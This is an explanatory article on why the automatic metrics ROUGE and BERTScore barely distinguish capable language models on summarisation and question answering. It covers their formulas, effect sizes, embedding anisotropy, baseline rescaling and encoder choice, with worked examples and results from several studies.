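# Why ROUGE and BERTScore barely separate strong language models on summarisation and question answering

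## How ROUGE and BERTScore score a text, and what it means to separate two models

ROUGE and BERTScore are automatic metrics that score computer-generated text by its similarity to a reference, a text usually written by a person. For each item in a test set, such as a news article to summarise or a question to answer, a model produces a text called the candidate, and the metric compares it with the test set's reference for that item. The model's system score is its average score across all items, and researchers rank models by their system scores.

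Both metrics rest on the rough assumption that a text resembling what a competent person wrote is probably good. They are convenient because they take little computing power, other researchers can reproduce the scores, and nobody has to read thousands of summaries. But when researchers compare capable large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the system scores often differ by no more than a point or two on a scale of 0 to 100, which is weak evidence about which model is better.

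### Origins and present use

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004 as a software package for evaluating summaries in place of a human judge. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced a metric designed for machine translation and image captioning, and tested it on the outputs of 363 systems for those two tasks. They argued that counting shared words, as older metrics do, penalises correct paraphrases. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", the word-matching metrics BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". They did not test BERTScore on summarisation or question answering, but other researchers later applied it to both.

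Both metrics remain in wide use. *Evaluation Should Not Ignore Variation* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined the 21 papers with "summarization" in the title at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. Nineteen (90%) used a metric that compares candidates with references; 71% used ROUGE and 52% used BERTScore.

*Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger count. It used several LLMs to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among the papers on text generation, it found ROUGE in 1,838 and BERTScore in 886, and the two dominate automatic evaluation of summaries. These counts are approximate, since the extraction agreed with human annotators only about 75% of the time on whether a paper used automatic metrics. Prompting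 an LLM to grade outputs has become more common than human evaluation, but researchers mostly use it alongside the older metrics, not in place of them.

In a small manual check for the same survey, annotators read 50 papers and noted, for each metric, whether the paper stated which quality it was supposed to measure. Such a statement accompanied 11% of the mentions of ROUGE and none of the mentions of BERTScore.

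Question answering is a partial exception to the pattern. Many of its test sets have answers of a word or two, and researchers often check only whether the candidate equals the reference. This check, called "exact match", appears in 27.1% of the 2025 papers on the task. ROUGE and BERTScore are more natural choices for answers of a sentence or more, because two people would almost never phrase such an answer identically.

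### ROUGE: counting shared words

ROUGE is a family of scores. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the candidate and reference share, ROUGE-2 counts the adjacent word pairs they share, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 both count shared *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* adjacent words, with *n* set to 1 and 2 respectively.

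Let $c_{cand}(g)$ be the number of times the *n*-gram $g$ occurs in the candidate, and $c_{ref}(g)$ the number of times it occurs in the reference. The overlap is

$$M = \sum_{g} \min\big(c_{cand}(g),\; c_{ref}(g)\big)$$

where the sum runs over distinct *n*-grams. Taking the smaller of the two counts, a step called clipping, stops a candidate from earning credit by repetition. If the reference contains "the" twice and the candidate consists of "the" seven times, the overlap is two.

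Precision is the share of the candidate's *n*-grams that match, and recall is the share of the reference's *n*-grams that match. F1 is their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of the two:

$$P = \frac{M}{N_{cand}}, \qquad R = \frac{M}{N_{ref}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $N_{cand}$ and $N_{ref}$ are the numbers of *n*-grams in the candidate and the reference. Lin originally designed ROUGE around recall, which is what the R stands for. But a candidate can gain recall just by being longer, and many current papers, including the one by Casola and colleagues, report F1 instead.

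ROUGE-L replaces $M$ with the length of the longest common subsequence, and $N_{cand}$ and $N_{ref}$ with the lengths of the two texts in words. The words of the subsequence must appear in the same order in both texts, but other words may come between them.

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count matching words and adjacent word pairs, so they can score a false sentence above a correct paraphrase. Suppose the reference is "The court dismissed the lawsuit on Friday", which has seven words and six adjacent pairs. A correct paraphrase, "A judge threw out the case Friday", shares only "the" and "Friday" with it, so precision and recall are both 2/7 and ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.286. No adjacent pair matches, so ROUGE-2 is 0. A false version, "The court upheld the lawsuit on Friday", matches six of seven words and four of six pairs, for a ROUGE-1 of 0.857 and a ROUGE-2 of 0.667.

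| Candidate | Correct? | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge threw out the case Friday | Yes | 0.286 | 0 | 0.286 |
| The court dismissed the lawsuit | Yes, but omits the day | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.833 |
| The court upheld the lawsuit on Friday | No | 0.857 | 0.667 | 0.857 |
| The lawsuit dismissed the court on Friday | No | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.714 |

The scrambled sentence in the last row gets a perfect ROUGE-1 because single-word counts ignore order. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L are used because they account for order, and both give the sentence a lower score. None of the three metrics ranks both correct candidates above both incorrect ones. ROUGE-2 comes closest, but it gives the paraphrase a score of zero.

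These are invented, extreme cases, and a single sentence is a harsh test for a metric that researchers normally average over a whole test set. When two models make such errors and paraphrases at similar rates, much of the distortion cancels in a comparison between them, but not when one paraphrases more freely than the other.

### BERTScore: matching similar words

BERTScore measures how similar two words are instead of checking whether they are identical. A neural network such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa splits each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called a contextual embedding because it depends on the surrounding sentence. For example, "court" gets a different vector in a report on a trial than in a report on a tennis match. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between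 their vectors, which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and can in principle fall to −1.

Let the reference have $k$ tokens with vectors $u_1, \dots, u_k$, and the candidate $\ell$ tokens with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_\ell$. All are scaled to length 1, so that the cosine of two vectors is simply their inner product, $u_i \cdot v_j$. For recall, the program compares each reference token with every candidate token, keeps the highest cosine, and averages these maxima over the reference. For precision it does the same starting from the candidate:

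$$R_{BERT} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{j}\,(u_i \cdot v_j), \qquad P_{BERT} = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \max_{i}\,(u_i \cdot v_j)$$

F1 combines precision and recall as in ROUGE. Papers usually multiply all these scores by 100, and points in the rest of this section are on that scale.

BERTScore matches tokens greedily, so each token gets its best partner even if another token already has the same one. *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality* (Deutsch and Roth, 2020) describes both ROUGE-1 and BERTScore as sums of the weights of links between tokens in the two texts. In ROUGE-1, links join only identical words and have weight 1, and each token can have at most one. In BERTScore, the weight is the cosine similarity, and every token has a link, however poor its best partner is.

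In the court example, this helps both the paraphrase and the false version. In the paraphrase, "judge" can now pair with "court" and "case" with "lawsuit", and each pair gets most of the credit for an exact match. In the false version, "upheld" and "dismissed" are likely to have similar embeddings, because both describe what a court does with a case and they occupy the same place in otherwise identical sentences. The other six words still pair with identical words. So BERTScore narrows the gap between the two candidates' scores, but no step in it would put the true one ahead.

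Averaging narrows it further. Suppose one token's best match has a cosine of 0.90 instead of a perfect 1.00. This lowers recall by 0.10/7, or 1.4 points, in a reference of seven tokens, but by only about 0.2 points in one of 43 tokens, a typical length for a news summary. The true effect of changing a word would differ somewhat, because the vectors of neighbouring tokens change as well, but averaging over more tokens still reduces the contribution of each. A wrong word can reverse a summary's meaning and still be only one of dozens of terms in the average.

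Zhang and colleagues partly address this by weighting tokens by inverse document frequency, which is larger for rarer tokens. If a token $w$ occurs in $m$ of the $M$ reference sentences of a test set, its weight is $-\log(m/M)$. A token in every reference gets a weight of 0, and one in a single reference out of a hundred gets about 4.6. Weighted recall then depends much more on "lawsuit" than on "the". The weighting is optional, and Casola and colleagues ran a common implementation with its default settings, which leave it off. It would not help with "upheld" anyway, because that word is rare but still has a close match.

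### Telling two models apart

*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses the term validity for how well a metric distinguishes a text that answers the item from an unrelated text. Discriminative power is how well the metric distinguishes one model's outputs from another's. A metric can be good at one and bad at the other, which matters when interpreting a small gap between two models' scores.

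A metric can separate two models without measuring whether their answers are good. A word count, for example, would reliably separate a terse model from a long-winded one, but it wouldn't show whether either had answered the question. Conversely, Krishnappa and colleagues tested a metric that computes one embedding for each whole text and takes the cosine between them. It separated real answers from unrelated ones by a wide margin but gave five different models nearly the same score.

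To put such margins on a common scale, they use an effect size, Cohen's *d*, which is a difference of means divided by a standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a} - \bar{b}}{s}$$

For validity, $\bar{a}$ is a model's average score when each answer is paired with its own item, and $\bar{b}$ is its average when each answer is paired with a different item. For discriminative power, $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the system scores of two models. The standard deviation $s$ measures how much scores vary from item to item. By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The whole-text cosine metric had a *d* of about 2 for validity and below 0.1 for discriminative power.

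The RECOM dataset shows why a gap in points should be divided by the standard deviation. It contains questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit and users' replies to them. Five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered 11,528 of the questions, with instructions to stay under 50 words, and each answer received the ROUGE score of its best match among the replies. Falcon3-10B averaged 25.1 points on ROUGE-1 and Mistral-7B averaged 23.3. This 1.8-point lead is small compared with the variation across questions, though it would look respectable in a results table. The standard deviation was 13.9 points for Falcon and 8.5 for Mistral. Dividing the lead by the pooled standard deviation, about 11.5, gives a *d* of 0.16. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen Falcon answer would outscore a randomly chosen Mistral answer about 54% of the time.

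The widest ROUGE-L gap was between Falcon, at 21.8, and Granite3.1-Dense-8B, at 16.7. Krishnappa and colleagues report a *d* of 0.40 for it, which corresponds to about 61 times in 100 on the same assumption. (The pooled standard deviation would give 0.48. Their divisor was probably the spread of the question-by-question differences, which is a legitimate choice, but a reader comparing effect sizes across papers has to know which one the authors made.)

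Statistical significance tests whether a gap could plausibly come from which items happened to be in the test set, not how large the gap is. With enough items, almost any gap is significant. With 11,528 questions per model, a *d* of about 0.03 is enough in a simple comparison of two averages. The 1.8-point gap between Falcon and Mistral on ROUGE-1 is about twelve times its standard error, so it certainly exists, but it is still small. For this reason, Krishnappa and colleagues treat significance only as a sanity check. On a test set of 100 items with the same spread, the same gap would be only about 1.1 standard errors, and a new sample of items could easily reverse the order. Readers cannot tell these two cases apart if a paper reports only the averages.

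Even a large effect size does not show what the metric has detected. In the court example, the false sentence scores 57 ROUGE-1 points higher. A gap therefore also has to be compared with quality, which in practice means human judgement, and quality has more than one dimension. Casola and colleagues asked three master's students in computational linguistics to rate summaries of 48 documents from GUMSum, a collection that covers twelve genres. For consistency with the source, the students gave GPT-4o an average of 4.61 out of 5 and a small Llama 3 model 4.14, a medium-sized difference relative to the spread of the ratings. For coherence, they gave Llama 4.71 and GPT-4o 4.42. BERTScore put Llama ahead by 0.16 points. Whether that is a success depends on which quality the score was supposed to track, and most papers in the manual check above did not specify one.

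Close system scores have at least two possible explanations. The models may be about equally good, in which case the close scores are correct, or they may differ in ways that barely affect the scores. The scores alone don't show which explanation applies, and both may apply to the same two models for different qualities.

### Where the scores bunch

Casola and colleagues had four LLMs (Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters) summarise documents from three collections, and their results show the usual pattern. All four are well behind the models of late 2026, but they differ greatly from one another. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were leading commercial systems in 2024, while the Llama model is small enough to run on a laptop. The table gives the lowest and highest system score in each collection, with the five models of RECOM for comparison. The BERTScore values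 are raw F1 scores, without the linear rescaling that some papers apply.

| Test set | Task | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | News summaries | 35.9–37.5 | 15.7–18.1 | 31.6–32.8 | 89.7–90.1 |
| GUMSum | One-sentence summaries, 12 genres | 43.5–47.0 | 18.7–20.0 | 34.2–35.3 | 90.2–90.4 |
| DUC2004 | Headline-length news summaries | 37.4–47.7 | 12.7–20.9 | 32.8–41.7 | 89.9–91.3 |
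| RECOM | Answers to open questions | 22.2–25.1 | 5.4–7.2 | 16.7–21.8 | 85.3–86.6 |

ROUGE scores fall in the lower or middle part of the scale, roughly between 22 and 48 for ROUGE-1 and between 5 and 21 for ROUGE-2, while raw BERTScore falls near the top, between 85 and 92. Within each test set, the models score close together on both metrics, and closest on BERTScore. The BERTScores of four very different LLMs fall within half a point of each other on SummEval and within a quarter of a point on GUMSum.

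The ranking of the models also depends on the metric. On SummEval, the small Llama model has the highest ROUGE-1 score and GPT-4o the lowest, but BERTScore puts GPT-4o ahead of Llama by 0.06 points. On GUMSum, each of the three models leads on at least one metric: GPT-4o on ROUGE-1, Llama on ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and Claude on BERTScore.

The models span ten ROUGE-1 points on DUC2004, more than on GUMSum or SummEval, but DUC2004 summaries had to fit in 75 characters and the references average about 12 tokens, so each shared word adds a lot to the score. If a candidate is as long as its reference, one more shared word adds 100 divided by that length. That is about 8.4 points on DUC2004, 1.9 on GUMSum, where references average 52 tokens, and 2.3 on SummEval, where they average 43. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models is therefore about 1.2 shared words per summary on DUC2004,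 1.8 on GUMSum and 0.7 on SummEval. On SummEval, the lowest-scoring of the four models could close the gap by matching one more word per summary, even a minor one such as "on". These are rough estimates, because real candidates vary in length and the scores take the best match among several references.

No such conversion exists for BERTScore, and a point of BERTScore is not equivalent to a point of ROUGE. Casola and colleagues caution that a ten-point gain in BERTScore might indicate a much larger improvement than a ten-point gain in ROUGE-1, because BERTScore values sit so close together. A gap of 0.4 could therefore reflect a larger improvement than it appears to. Zhang and colleagues noticed in 2019 that the scores occupy only a small part of the range that the cosine allows, and suspected that the geometry of the embeddings was the cause.

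## Why BERTScore values crowd into a narrow band

On English text with the usual encoder, BERTScore gives two unrelated sentences about 83 points out of 100. That leaves about 17 points for everything from an irrelevant text to an exact copy of the reference. Unrelated sentences score this high because the metric pairs each token with its best match in the other text, even when no match is good, and because the embeddings of almost any two tokens have a high cosine similarity.

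### Best matches between unrelated texts

For each reference token, BERTScore keeps only the highest cosine with any candidate token, so even unrelated texts can score high. Suppose a reference token's cosines with the tokens of an unrelated candidate average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.05. (The average is realistic for RoBERTa, but the spread is invented.) If the cosines were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would average about 0.79 in a candidate of 20 tokens and about 0.81 in one of 40. Unrelated texts also share tokens such as "the", "of" and full stops, which can raise the score further.

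Best matching also means that BERTScore penalises omissions only slightly. Suppose a 43-token reference names a defendant once, in a single token, and the candidate omits the name. ROUGE-1 recall loses 1/43, or 2.3 points. BERTScore still matches the name to the most similar token in the candidate, with a similarity of 0.81 in the example above, so recall loses only 0.19/43, or 0.4 points. That is also the gap between the highest and lowest of the four LLMs on SummEval in the previous section.

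### Why the embeddings of random words are similar

An encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa processes a text in successive layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every token. If the vectors in a layer pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words would be 0. Ethayarajh (2019) tested this in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* by running sentences through the language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, sampling 1,000 occurrences of words from different contexts, and averaging the cosines between their vectors in each layer.

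The average cosine between words was above 0 in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which does not yet use context. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply until any two words had a cosine of almost 1 in the last layer. Researchers call such vectors anisotropic, meaning that they are not spread evenly in all directions. Ethayarajh pictured them as lying in a narrow cone.

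A cosine is hard to interpret without knowing the average cosine between random words. As Ethayarajh points out, a cosine of 0.95 would indicate close similarity if random words averaged 0. If they averaged 0.99, two words with a cosine of 0.95 would be less alike than a random pair.

#### The dispute over the narrow cone

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) object in *IsoScore* that the average cosine does not measure anisotropy. Mathematically, a set of points is isotropic if it varies equally in every direction around its mean. The average cosine depends instead on how far that mean is from the origin, where the angles are measured. A round cloud of points far from the origin has an average cosine near 1, because all the points lie in nearly the same direction from the origin. Subtracting the mean from every point brings the average cosine to about 0 without changing the cloud's shape.

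IsoScore runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the fraction of dimensions that the points use evenly. It was below 0.18 for every contextual model tested, including BERT and GPT-2. The IsoScore paper therefore agrees with earlier work that the embeddings are very uneven, and finds them more so than that work had suggested. It disputes both that the embeddings must form a narrow cone and that the unevenness grows in deeper layers.

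Rudman and colleagues also found lower average cosines than Ethayarajh did. They suspect sampling noise, because they used 250,000 pairs of words and earlier studies used as few as 1,000. This explanation is weak because the average of 1,000 independent cosines has a standard error of at most about 0.03, far too small to turn a low average into one near 1. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, sampled 500,000 pairs and still found an average cosine of 0.885 in GPT-2's last layer.

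For BERTScore, the dispute is mostly about terminology. The metric compares token embeddings by the angle between them, measured from the origin, so scores all rise when the embeddings cluster far from the origin, whatever the cluster's shape.

#### A few dominant dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel traced the high cosines to a few of the 768 dimensions in the models they tested. The cosine of two vectors is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate each dimension's contribution to the average. In the last layer of RoBERTa, one dimension accounts for 66% of the average cosine, and the top three together account for 94.5%. In the last layer of another model, XLNet, the largest dimension has an average value of 180, while the others average about −0.08.

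For each model, the table gives their results for the layer with the highest average cosine. Word2Vec and GloVe are older methods that give a word the same vector in every context. The last column shows how much of the variation in cosine between pairs of tokens can still be predicted after removing the largest dimension.

| Model | Average cosine of random tokens | Share from the largest dimension | Variation still predictable without it |
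|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 99.8% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 99% |

The last column matters because a large dimension is not necessarily a problem. Suppose one dimension has the same value $c$ in every vector, and the other dimensions form a vector of length $\rho$. If $\theta$ is the angle between two tokens in those other dimensions, the cosine of the full vectors is

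$$\frac{c^2 + \rho^2\cos\theta}{c^2+\rho^2} = a + (1-a)\cos\theta, \qquad a = \frac{c^2}{c^2+\rho^2}$$

With $a = 0.7$, values that would have fallen between 0 and 1 now fall between 0.7 and 1. Every difference shrinks to 30% of its former size, so each token keeps the same best match and the candidates keep the same ranking.

In the later layers of these models, however, the dominant dimensions also vary from token to token. In BERT's layer 11, removing a single dimension almost completely changes which pairs of tokens count as similar. Timkey and van Schijndel found that these dimensions correlate strongly with punctuation and with a token's position in the text, and that the models' predictions depend on them less than the cosines do. So part of a cosine may reflect a token's position rather than its meaning. They recommend standardising each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing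 by its standard deviation. This made cosines agree better with human judgements of word similarity.

They did not test BERTScore, and their RoBERTa model has 12 layers, while the version usually used for BERTScore has 24. But recent work suggests that the problem persists in newer encoders. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) found that on encoders with crowded embeddings, cosine did worse than measures based on ranks or absolute differences, which a few large coordinates cannot dominate. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) examines a test for social bias that compares cosines between groups of words. It warns that anisotropy can compress or inflate the differences, and proposes whitening, which removes correlations between dimensions and gives them equal variance.

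### Rescaling against random sentences

Zhang and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy, which leaves the embeddings alone and changes only the scale of the final score. For each language and encoder, they formed a million pairs of random sentences from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and averaged the BERTScore of these pairs. They call this average the baseline, $b$. The rescaled score is

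$$s' = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

where $s$ is the raw score on a scale of 0 to 1. A raw score equal to the baseline becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. They apply the same formula to precision, recall and F1.

Rescaling also makes the effect of an omission easier to interpret. If a candidate text omits one token of a 43-token reference, and that token's best remaining match is about as good as the baseline, rescaled recall falls by about 1/43, or 2.3 points, the same as for ROUGE-1.

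#### The numbers in one study

RECOM, the study of answers to Reddit questions introduced above, reports both raw and rescaled scores. Granite3.1-Dense-8B had the lowest raw F1 of the five models, 85.34, and Qwen2.5-7B had the highest, 86.59. After rescaling, these became 19.78 and 26.62. Solving the formula for $b$ gives the same baseline for both models:

$$b = \frac{0.8534 - 0.1978}{1 - 0.1978} \approx \frac{0.8659 - 0.2662}{1-0.2662} \approx 0.817$$

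Rescaling therefore stretches every difference by a factor of $1/(1-0.817)$, or about 5.5. The gap between the two models grows from 1.25 points to 6.84. But the variation from question to question grows by the same factor:

| | Raw F1 | Rescaled F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Granite3.1-Dense-8B, average | 85.34 | 19.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average | 86.59 | 26.62 |
| Gap | 1.25 | 6.84 |
| Granite3.1-Dense-8B, standard deviation | 1.5 | 8.4 |
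| Qwen2.5-7B, standard deviation | 2.6 | 14 |
| Gap divided by pooled standard deviation (*d*) | 0.59 | 0.59 |

(Krishnappa and colleagues report a *d* of 0.53 for this pair, again because they use a different divisor.)

This result holds whatever the particular numbers are. Subtracting $b$ from every score moves all the averages equally and leaves the standard deviations alone. Dividing by $1-b$ then multiplies the gaps and the standard deviations by the same factor, so *d* does not change. Because $1-b$ is positive, the order of the models stays the same too. Rescaling also leaves the results of significance tests and the correlation with human ratings unchanged, as long as all the scores use the same baseline. Zhang and colleagues say that rescaling is meant only to make scores more readable.

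#### How the scale misleads

Readers who don't know the baseline can easily misjudge both the level of a score and the size of a gap. In RECOM, a raw F1 of 85 is only about three points above the baseline, although it looks like a good mark. Qwen's raw score is 1.5% higher than Granite's and its rescaled score is 35% higher, but both percentages describe the same answers, and neither measures how much better Qwen is.

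Rounding scores in such a narrow band can erase the differences between models. The four LLMs on SummEval scored between 89.7 and 90.1, so a paper that reports BERTScore as a fraction with two decimals would print 0.90 for all of them. An extra decimal place would fix this.

Rescaled scores can also be misleading. The baseline is an average, although Zhang and colleagues call it an empirical lower bound, so individual texts can score below it. The lowest rescaled precision of any Qwen answer in RECOM was −64 points. Zero also corresponds to chance only when each candidate has one reference. RECOM's questions have many replies, and the usual practice is to keep the score of the best-matching one. Taking this maximum over replies raises the score of unrelated texts, just as taking a maximum over tokens does. When Krishnappa and colleagues paired answers with the wrong questions, the rescaled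 F1 averaged within three points of zero across all replies, but 12 to 18 points when they kept only the best reply.

#### Why the narrow band does not explain weak discrimination

Crowding is not the main reason that BERTScore barely separates capable models, because rescaling spreads the scores out more than fivefold and changes no effect size. ROUGE scores for capable models also lie close together, even though ROUGE uses no embeddings. The whole-text cosine metric in RECOM barely separates the models either, although it gives unrelated answers an average of about 5 points and real ones about 29.

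The geometry of the embeddings may still distort scores after rescaling. Rescaling exactly reverses a uniform compression, like the one produced by a constant dimension. It cannot remove the influence of dimensions that vary with punctuation or position, because it happens after the metric has matched tokens and averaged their similarities. Removing that influence would require changing the embeddings before matching, or using different ones.

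### The choice of encoder and layer

BERTScore can use any encoder, and its scores depend on both the encoder and the layer. Zhang and colleagues tried twelve encoders and recommend the 24-layer RoBERTa-large for English. To choose a layer for each encoder, they compared the scores with human ratings of translations from 2016. Agreement dropped markedly in the final layers, and the best layer was usually in the middle or upper part of the network: layer 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large, 9 of 12 for the smaller BERT, and 5 of 12 for the smaller XLNet. The final layers are often the most anisotropic, which may partly explain the drop. But they also specialise in the encoder's training task, such as predicting hidden words, so the drop does not prove that anisotropy caused it.

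The baseline changes with these settings. The raw and rescaled scores that Zhang and colleagues published for several translation systems imply a baseline of about 0.831 for layer 17 of RoBERTa-large. For German text scored with multilingual BERT, it is about 0.615. A raw score of 86.7 would therefore rescale to 66 with the multilingual encoder, but only 21 with RoBERTa-large. Krishnappa and colleagues have a baseline of 0.817 because they used layer 12 of RoBERTa-large instead of layer 17.

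Raw scores from different settings are therefore not comparable, and rescaling only partly fixes this. Rescaling gives unrelated sentences one fixed score and identical texts another, whichever encoder is used, but a loose paraphrase may score halfway between the two under one encoder and much closer to the top under another. A rescaled 40 in one paper and a rescaled 45 in another do not show which model is better unless both papers used the same encoder, layer and test set.

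Unlike rescaling, changing the encoder can also change the order of the models, because different embeddings produce different matches. On individual Czech-to-English translations from 2017, the correlation between BERTScore F1 and human ratings was 0.61 with the smaller XLNet, 0.65 with the smaller BERT, 0.71 with RoBERTa-large, and 0.72 with a RoBERTa-large further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. These results do not establish which encoder is best for summaries, because two good summaries may select different facts, while a good translation has to convey the same content as the reference.

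#### Newer encoders

Zhang and colleagues tested encoders from 2019 or earlier, and much larger language models now exist. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these larger models make better embeddings for BERTScore. The researchers computed BERTScore on French speech transcripts, using every layer of a range of encoders and of generative LLMs such as Qwen3 and Gemma. For each recording, people had chosen the better of two automatic transcripts, and the researchers counted how often BERTScore made the same choice.

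The best layer again depended on the model. Middle layers often did best, but for several models the last layer was better, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict which to use. The two best models were Sentence-CamemBERT-large, a French encoder with extra training on sentence similarity, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an LLM adapted to produce embeddings. The French encoder did about as well as the best LLMs despite being far smaller.

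In a related test too, the largest model was not the best at measuring similarity, even though it was the most capable at writing text. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues also computed one vector for each whole transcript, by averaging its last-layer token vectors, and compared these vectors by cosine. On pairs where all the human judges agreed, this metric matched their choice 90% of the time with Sentence-CamemBERT-large and 89% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, but only 68% with Qwen3.5-35B. Counting wrong characters matched it 77% of the time.

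A better encoder can therefore improve how BERTScore ranks two candidates, at least for transcripts. The gain may not carry over to summaries, because a recording has a single correct transcript, while two good summaries of the same article can have few words in common.

As the choice of encoders grows, readers can learn less from the name "BERTScore" about how a paper computed its scores. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), which evaluates machine-generated code comments, uses the name for all its encoder-based metrics, whether the encoder was trained on code or on ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues label some of their results with a short code that records the encoder, the layer and the software version. Readers need those details, and need to know whether the scores were rescaled, to reproduce a BERTScore or compare it with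 another.

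## What the scores reward: topic and wording more than facts and inference

ROUGE and BERTScore give credit for every match between the candidate and the reference, however little the matched word contributes to the meaning. Capable models usually write about the right people, places and events, so they all get most of this credit. They differ more in whether they get the details right, and a detail often depends on a single word.

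An inference is a conclusion that the model draws from the source but that the source does not state. If an article reports that a carmaker sold 50,000 cars in 2024 and 40,000 in 2025, a summary saying that sales "fell by a fifth" contains an inference. If the model writes "rose by a fifth" instead, only one word is wrong, but the summary misleads its reader about the main point. Getting a number wrong, or adding or dropping a "not", can mislead the reader just as much.

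### How averaging dilutes one wrong word

If the candidate and the reference each have 60 words, losing one match costs 1/60, or about 1.7 points of ROUGE-1.

Now suppose that two models write equally good summaries, except that one makes an error of this kind in 5% of its summaries and the other in 15%. The gap between their system scores is

$$0.10 \times \frac{100}{60} \approx 0.17 \text{ points}$$

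Users would care a great deal about such a difference in accuracy, but a results table with one decimal place would barely show it. The other metrics give similar results:

| Metric | Cost of one wrong word, in points | Gap if 10% more summaries contain one |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-L | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-2 | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore, raw | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| BERTScore, rescaled | 1.0 | 0.10 |

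ROUGE-2 loses more because a wrong word changes two of the 59 pairs of adjacent words. The BERTScore calculation uses assumed values of 0.90 instead of 1.00 for the cosine of the wrong word's best match, and 0.831 for the rescaling baseline.

Harmless differences in wording can easily change the score by more than these amounts. If the less accurate model matches one more "the" or "of" in the reference per summary, it gains 1.7 points of ROUGE-1, ten times what it loses from its extra errors.

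Variation between items can also hide the gap. In RECOM, the study of Reddit answers, ROUGE-1 had a pooled standard deviation of about 11.5 points. With that spread, a gap of 0.17 points is an effect size of 0.014. A simple comparison of averages would need about 75,000 summaries per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Scoring both models on the same articles would lower that number, but few test sets are close to that size.

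Writing "rose" instead of "fell" lowers a summary's ROUGE-1 score only if the reference contains "fell". If the reference says that sales "dropped 20%", neither word has a match, and the true and false summaries get the same score.

### How much of a score comes from shared facts

In *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality* (2021), the published version of their 2020 paper, Deutsch and Roth measured how much of a score comes from shared facts. They used summaries from TAC 2008, an evaluation campaign in which 58 systems summarised 48 sets of about ten documents each. Experts had already marked the small facts, called content units, in these summaries and in the four human-written references for each set, giving two phrases the same label if they expressed the same fact.

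Both metrics amount to a sum of weighted links between words in the two texts. Deutsch and Roth found that links between words with the same content unit made up, on average, 25% of the total weight for ROUGE-1 and 15% for BERTScore. The ROUGE figure is an upper bound because a repeated word can be paired in more than one way, and they chose the most favourable pairing.

Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned on Monday after losing the vote" and the candidate is "The minister will face the vote on Monday". They share six words (two occurrences of "the", plus "minister", "vote", "on" and "Monday"), which gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.71. Yet the candidate omits the resignation and the defeat, and it puts the vote in the future.

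Shared facts account for a smaller share of BERTScore partly because it matches every token to some token in the other text, and poor matches add to the total without reflecting a shared fact.

A share of 100% is unrealistic for two independently written summaries, so both figures are better compared with the share for QAEval, a metric that generates questions from the reference and looks for the answers in the candidate. On average, matches within the same content unit made up 42% of QAEval's score. They made up at least half of the score for 46% of summaries with QAEval, but only 4% with ROUGE and none with BERTScore.

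BERTScore uses embeddings, but it correlated no better than ROUGE-1 with the experts' count of shared facts. Across individual summaries, both metrics had a correlation of 0.59 with that count and 0.74 with each other.

#### Topic words, stopwords and grammatical relations

In a second analysis, Deutsch and Roth sorted the matches by grammar. They counted matching nouns, names, verbs, numerals and similar words as signs of a shared topic. As a proxy for shared information, they counted only verbs that matched along with their subject, object or both. They also counted stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "of". Besides TAC 2008, they used summaries that two neural systems, from 2017 and 2019, produced from CNN and Daily Mail articles.

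| Share of matched weight | ROUGE-1, TAC 2008 | BERTScore, TAC 2008 | ROUGE-1, CNN/Daily Mail | BERTScore, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic words | 70.6% | 57.9% | 75.0% | 59.2% |
| Stopwords | 54.6% | 32.4% | 48.4% | 28.7% |
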